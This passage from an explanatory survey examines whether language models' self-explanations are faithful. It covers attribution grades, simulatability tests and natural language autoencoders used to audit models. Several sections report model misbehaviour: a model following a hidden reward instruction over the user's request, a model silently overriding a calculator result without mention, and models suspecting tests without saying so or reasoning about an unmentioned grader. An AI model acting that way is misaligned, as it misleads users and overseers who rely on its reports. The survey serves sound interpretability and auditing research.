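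The improvements did not transfer between attribution methods. After training on integrated-gradients scores, the models' average LIME rank grades on the same dataset changed by less than 0.002. The researchers conclude that self-consistency has several dimensions and that each method captures a different notion of importance. They argue that training did not exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity improved even though they had optimised only rank correlation. This is weak evidence, because both measures use the same attribution scores and any quirk in those scores would affect both. The LIME test, which used different scores, showed no improvement.

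Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used attributions to write explanations for training. They replaced the words of a text with "[REDACTED]" one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's chosen label fell. The word whose replacement caused the largest fall became the basis of a target explanation, in which the model had to name the word, redact it, or replace it with another that would change the label. These leave-one-out scores aren't complete, but finding the most influential word doesn't require scores that add up.

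They trained two versions of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 such explanations at a time. They then counted how often the model's label changed when they acted on an explanation by removing or replacing the word. The table gives the results for the larger version before and after training.

| Style | Sentiment of short posts | Relation between two sentences | Topic of news items |
|---|---|---|---|
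| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redact the word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replace the word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Seven of the nine results improved. Some low percentages are better than they look. In a sample of the sentiment data, redacting the target word changed the label only 30.4% of the time. With two labels, no other single word could do better, so a model that reaches 25.5% is fairly close to that limit.

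Training in one style also improved the others in many cases. A model trained to name influential words became better at replacing them, which suggests that it learned more than a format. Across tasks, only the naming style improved reliably. The test is not fully independent of the training, because it checks two of the styles with the same kind of redaction that produced the training targets. Still, the test measures a change in the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than agreement between two lists of scores.

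The targets can't teach a model to describe how words interact. For "not good", removing "not" changes the toy model's output by 3 and removing "good" changes it by 1, so the target is "not". That is the right word, but the training example doesn't include the fact that "not" reverses "good". Doi and colleagues found that the benefits in the naming style extended to explanations of several words, but these were still lists of words.

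### A necessary check?

There are good reasons to compare verbal explanations with attributions. Attribution scores come from the model's behaviour, whereas a human judge can rate only how plausible an explanation sounds. The scores also cover the whole input, so they can draw attention to words that nobody thought to test. If an applicant's postcode has the highest score in a loan decision and the explanation discusses only income, someone should investigate the mismatch.

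A faithful explanation doesn't necessarily get a high grade. The grade also depends on the attribution method, the baseline and the way of comparing the lists, none of which the explanation determines. When an explanation and a list of scores disagree, the scores may be misleading. By the impossibility theorem, complete and linear scores can't in general determine even whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. Single-feature scores also can't confirm or refute a claim about a relation, such as "'not' reverses 'good'", because models with and without that relation can have the same scores.

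Herrewijnen and colleagues identify a problem specific to self-explanations. Asking a model to explain its prediction can influence the prediction, so scores computed from a prompt without that request may describe a different decision. More generally, they argue that existing methods for evaluating faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations.

Despite these objections, attributions can still provide a weaker check on explanations. A nonzero exact Baseline Shapley value proves that the feature changes the output for at least one combination of the other features' baseline and actual values. It therefore supports an explanation that cites the feature as an influence, but not any particular account of how the feature works. A score of 0 proves much less, because opposite effects can cancel or the feature's baseline can match its actual value. For example, "not" scores 0 when the baseline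 is "not", even though adding it to "good" lowers the toy model's output by 3. If an explanation cites a feature with a low score or omits one with a high score, that is a reason to change the feature and rerun the model.

Verbal explanations can also help produce attributions. Teofili and colleagues use a model's self-explanations as guesses about which features matter, then test those features by altering them. They report that their method, ELLMER, produced explanations about as good as those from established attribution and counterfactual methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost.

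## Tests that do without attributions

CC-SHAP and similar grades depend on all the choices that go into an attribution. Two other kinds of test avoid those choices because they don't need a score for each input feature. One measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. The other measures how well a second network can rebuild the first network's internal state from a verbal description of it.

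### Predicting the next answer

An explanation has high simulatability if it helps someone predict the model's answers to other inputs. To measure this, a tester shows a judge, who may be a person or another language model, a question and the model's answer. The judge then predicts the model's answer to a second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The gain is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

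The subtraction removes credit for anything the judge could have guessed without the explanation, so a correct explanation can end up with no credit. A judge who sees the toy model treat "not good" as a complaint will probably guess that it treats "good" as praise. The explanation "'not' reverses 'good'" leads to the same guess, so its gain for that question is zero.

Hong and Roth used this test to compare verbalised attributions with self-explanations. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. Some of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 cannot be answered from the passage. Three small language models answered the first question and explained their answers, and GPT-5-mini predicted what they would answer to the second. The table shows the gains in percentage points, counting a prediction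 as correct only if it exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Post hoc self-explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Template quoting the top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template quoting the top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Template naming only the top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
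| Top evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Chain of thought did best, followed by the quoted sentence. But this ranking may have little to do with how well the explanations describe the models. The judge's prompts contained the two questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore gives the judge facts that otherwise only the model would have.

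One of the first questions was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The template quotes a whole sentence from the passage, and that sentence also mentions a related invention from 1804. The rewritten version keeps only the patent. If the second question were about the 1804 invention, the quotation would help the judge and the rewritten version would not. This could explain why rewriting lost most of the gain and why the single word "Arthur" was no help. It doesn't explain why adding the top word to the quoted sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama, since the judge still had the full quotation.

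The attribution scores helped to choose the sentence. For Llama, the top-ranked sentence gave a gain of 16.9 points, while a randomly chosen one gave only 4.5. But a sentence that matters for the first question may also contain the answer to the second, especially since SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions imitate answerable ones about the same passage.

The benefit of quoted sentences also depended on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 rather than GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers, the gain from quoted sentences fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from chains of thought was still 17.9. In another experiment, Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, using either its answers alone or its answers and explanations. Adding chains of thought improved the imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. Adding quoted sentences changed the results by between −1.0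 and 0.2 points.

These results are not evidence for or against completeness. The scores came from L-SHAP, a local approximation to Shapley values, and Hong and Roth don't report that the scores add up to the change in output. Local approximations generally save time by ignoring combinations of distant features, which can keep the scores from adding up to that change. The templates also leave out the scores.

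### Explanations written by other models

If an explanation helps predict a model's answers because it describes how that model decides, it should help much less in predicting a different model's answers. Hong and Roth tested this by giving the judge one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another's answers. Llama's chain of thought raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on those of the other two models.

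That comparison is not quite fair, because the gain also depends on which model the judge is trying to predict. A fairer test keeps that model fixed and changes whose chain of thought the judge sees. When the judge was predicting Llama, Llama's own chain of thought gave a gain of 24.0 points, Qwen's gave 22.8 and Mistral's gave 19.0. Across all three models, a model's own chain of thought gave 0.4 to 5.0 points more than another model's, with an average difference of 2.0. So about nine-tenths of the gain came from information that another model's chain of thought could also provide.

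In one published example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the judge first predicted that the model would answer 1890. After seeing the chain of thought, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. The helpful information was a fact about the passage that any careful reader could have found.

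*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids the problem of the missing passage. Most of its questions are complete profiles, such as a patient's symptoms or an employee's job and salary, and the judge sees both the original profile and the new one. The new profile is a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, with five language models as judges. Its measure divides the gain by the room for improvement:

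normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points and the normalised gain is 10/30, or one-third. The study's normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. These are the shares of the judges' errors that the explanations removed, net of the correct predictions that some explanations turned into wrong ones. The raw gains were between 3.8 and 10.8 points.

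The average normalised gain varied a lot by subject: it was 42.8% for predictions of diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Part of the shortfall from 100% has nothing to do with the explanations, since a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. For Qwen3-32B, a judge that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%. The actual figure was 35.6%, so this inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

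The study then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This lowered the normalised gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The consistent drop supports the paper's conclusion that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

But 88% to 95% of the gain remained, close to the nine-tenths in the other study, and that part requires no self-knowledge. A capable model can work out from a patient's profile and diagnosis which symptoms probably mattered, and other models are likely to weigh them in a similar way. An explanation with a high gain is useful for prediction no matter who wrote it, but anyone who wants to treat it as a report on the model's own process should first subtract the gain from an outsider's explanation.

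*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could predict their own behaviour. Each model labelled film reviews and pairs of sentences, edited the text as little as possible so that it would give the opposite label, and then labelled the edited version. The share of edits that changed the label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When a model first had to identify the evidence for its original label, its edits were more plausible, in that they overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence, but they were less faithful because they changed the label less often.

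### Rebuilding an activation from text

The other test concerns a model's internal activity. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces an activation, a long list of numbers that the later layers use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that turns an activation into English and checks the result by turning it back. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into some more limited form, which here is a few short paragraphs. The method, developed at Anthropic, has four steps:

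1. Take an activation h from one layer of the model under study, at one token.
2. A verbaliser, which is a copy of that model, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. A reconstructor, which is a copy of the model's layers up to the same point, reads the description without seeing h and produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

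L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The fraction of variance explained compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor had an error of 0.15, its score would be 0.7.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on short summaries of texts, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked what a language model reading each text would be "thinking about". This brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style. The finished autoencoders for three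 Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

The two copies could have developed a private code that only looked like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The fraction of variance explained resembles completeness, since both compare what an explanation accounts for with a total measured from a reference point. The average activation serves as the baseline. But completeness holds exactly, by construction, for the change in one output on one input, while the fraction of variance explained describes an internal state, is averaged over many activations, and depends on how well training went.

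The difference matters because an activation can contain information that has no effect on the output. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers with variances of 99 and 1, and the output depends only on the second. A text that gave the first number exactly and ignored the second would explain 99% of the activation's variance but none of the output's. A complete attribution can't fail in this way because its total equals the change in output, although it may divide that total misleadingly.

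### High scores for false descriptions

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and that claims recurring over several tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved.

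They also deleted individual claims from the descriptions and measured the effect on reconstruction. On average, reconstruction worsened more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more when a deleted false claim was related to the text than when it was unrelated. These differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

In the summer of 2026, independent researchers replicated the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, to test how much the initial summaries matter. They trained one autoencoder on Claude's best guesses about what the model was thinking, and another on deliberately implausible guesses from Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the claims in the descriptions.

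| Initial summaries | Fraction of variance explained | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, but one made plausible claims roughly ten times as often as the other. Before reinforcement learning, 21% of the first autoencoder's claims were plausible, and the training reduced that share.

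Training did remove some useless material. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A sentence that never changes can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, but a false claim can if it varies with the text in a regular way.

Even the implausible descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the last word explained 0.67 of the variance, so a few correct details may be enough for most of the reconstruction. The replication is also a poor guide to how accurate the best autoencoders are. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of the autoencoder's claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were plausible, even though it explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either of the small autoencoders.

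In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used an even simpler method. They trained a reconstructor for another small model, Qwen3-8B, on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description, and it reached a respectable 0.64. The scores of different models aren't strictly comparable, but a quotation from the input can evidently account for much of an activation without explaining anything.

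### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such results follow from what the score measures. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify it, and a description can provide that information without accurately describing what the activation does.

Their example is an activation that responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might mention these words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation, while the rest is a claim about its role. If someone replaces that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score will change only as much as the new wording changes the reconstruction. Whether the claim is true has no separate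 effect on the score.

A true description can also fail to explain. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas. If a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only the first phrase helps a reader see how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that used only the state each phrase identifies would give both phrases the same score.

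Complete attributions have a similar weakness, since the toy model and a model in which "not" reverses nothing have the same attribution scores for "not good". In both cases, the result can be perfect even when the account of how the model works is false.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested part of this argument on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to rank descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the description of an activation above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation. The reconstructor ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, which could be due to chance, given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

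The harder test may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the autoencoder's original description is true. If a claim was already false before it was altered, both versions were wrong and the judge had no good reason to prefer either. On the other hand, the test covers only claims that someone can check against the conversation. Claims about what the model plans or intends are probably harder, and those are the claims people most want an autoencoder for.

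### Editing the words to change the model

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments in which researchers edited a description and used the result to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first half of a rhyming couplet, a line ending in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model already planned to rhyme it with "rabbit".

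They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor then produced one activation from the original text and another from the edited text. Subtracting the first from the second gave a direction Δ, which they added to the model's real activation:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd or incoherent.

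The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. Another experiment avoids this objection. A user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction offered a reward for even numbers, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting direction. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't name the numbers it made more likely, so the description seems to have captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment apparently doesn't work through Anthropic's public interface.

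Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits affected the model, but they point out that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They also note that the activation might represent a belief about rewards, the instructions themselves, or just a tendency towards certain answers, and that each would produce the same result. They are right about both points, but the method still has an advantage over most verbal explanations because its reconstructor can turn a sentence into a change inside the model. A user who doubts a claim can therefore edit it and see what happens, as Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend. If the edit doesn't alter the reconstruction, the score gives that claim no support. If it does, the user can apply the difference to the model and observe its behaviour.

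Other evidence came from outside the autoencoder. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer, which suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that faulty training data had caused the problem, a hypothesis that could have turned out to be false. They then found training examples with prompts translated into English and responses still in the original language.

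In another case, the researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features inside the model affect an output. So they used attributions to check the explanations, although the method doesn't need attributions to produce them.

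Such checks are hardest to find where they would be most useful. Anthropic also uses the descriptions to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, signs of this suspicion stayed the same or became rarer, as they had predicted. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The experiment makes it likely that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use, but it can't show that the difference is a belief about being tested.

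### Testing the descriptions on auditing tasks

Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble an auditor's work and have known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This held for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use when asked directly, and the descriptions conveyed some of it.

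They also tested whether the descriptions reveal the influence of a hint. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers asked it again without the square to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. A language model then had to work out the cause from a description of the activation at the square. Its success stopped improving after 100 of the 500 training steps.

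Several changes to the method improved results on most of the other tests but not on this one. The researchers fed activations from many layers and from earlier tokens to the verbaliser, and they rewarded accurate claims during a short final stage of training. This reward made the descriptions more accurate, whereas an earlier attempt to reward accuracy throughout training had reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vague.

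Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others that measured how well tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, predict whether editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. The tools did no better than the transcript alone. This test resembles the prediction test for self-explanations, and the result means that a text can allow a good reconstruction of an activation without improving predictions of the model's behaviour.

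Descriptions can become less useful while reconstruction improves. In two of the tests, one on the period of a book and the other on how the model had solved a mathematics problem, scores rose early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving. This is probably because the verbaliser has limited space, and details that help rebuild the activation can crowd out details that an auditor needs. A developer who used the fraction of variance explained to decide when to stop training could end up with a worse tool for these tasks.

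Anthropic nevertheless uses natural language autoencoders to audit its models before release. Bazzani and Mossing recount that researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), one reason Anthropic wants tools that inspect activations directly is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so a chain of thought may reveal less about them. Because the autoencoders' descriptions contain many false details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to read them for recurring themes and to confirm any hypothesis by another method.
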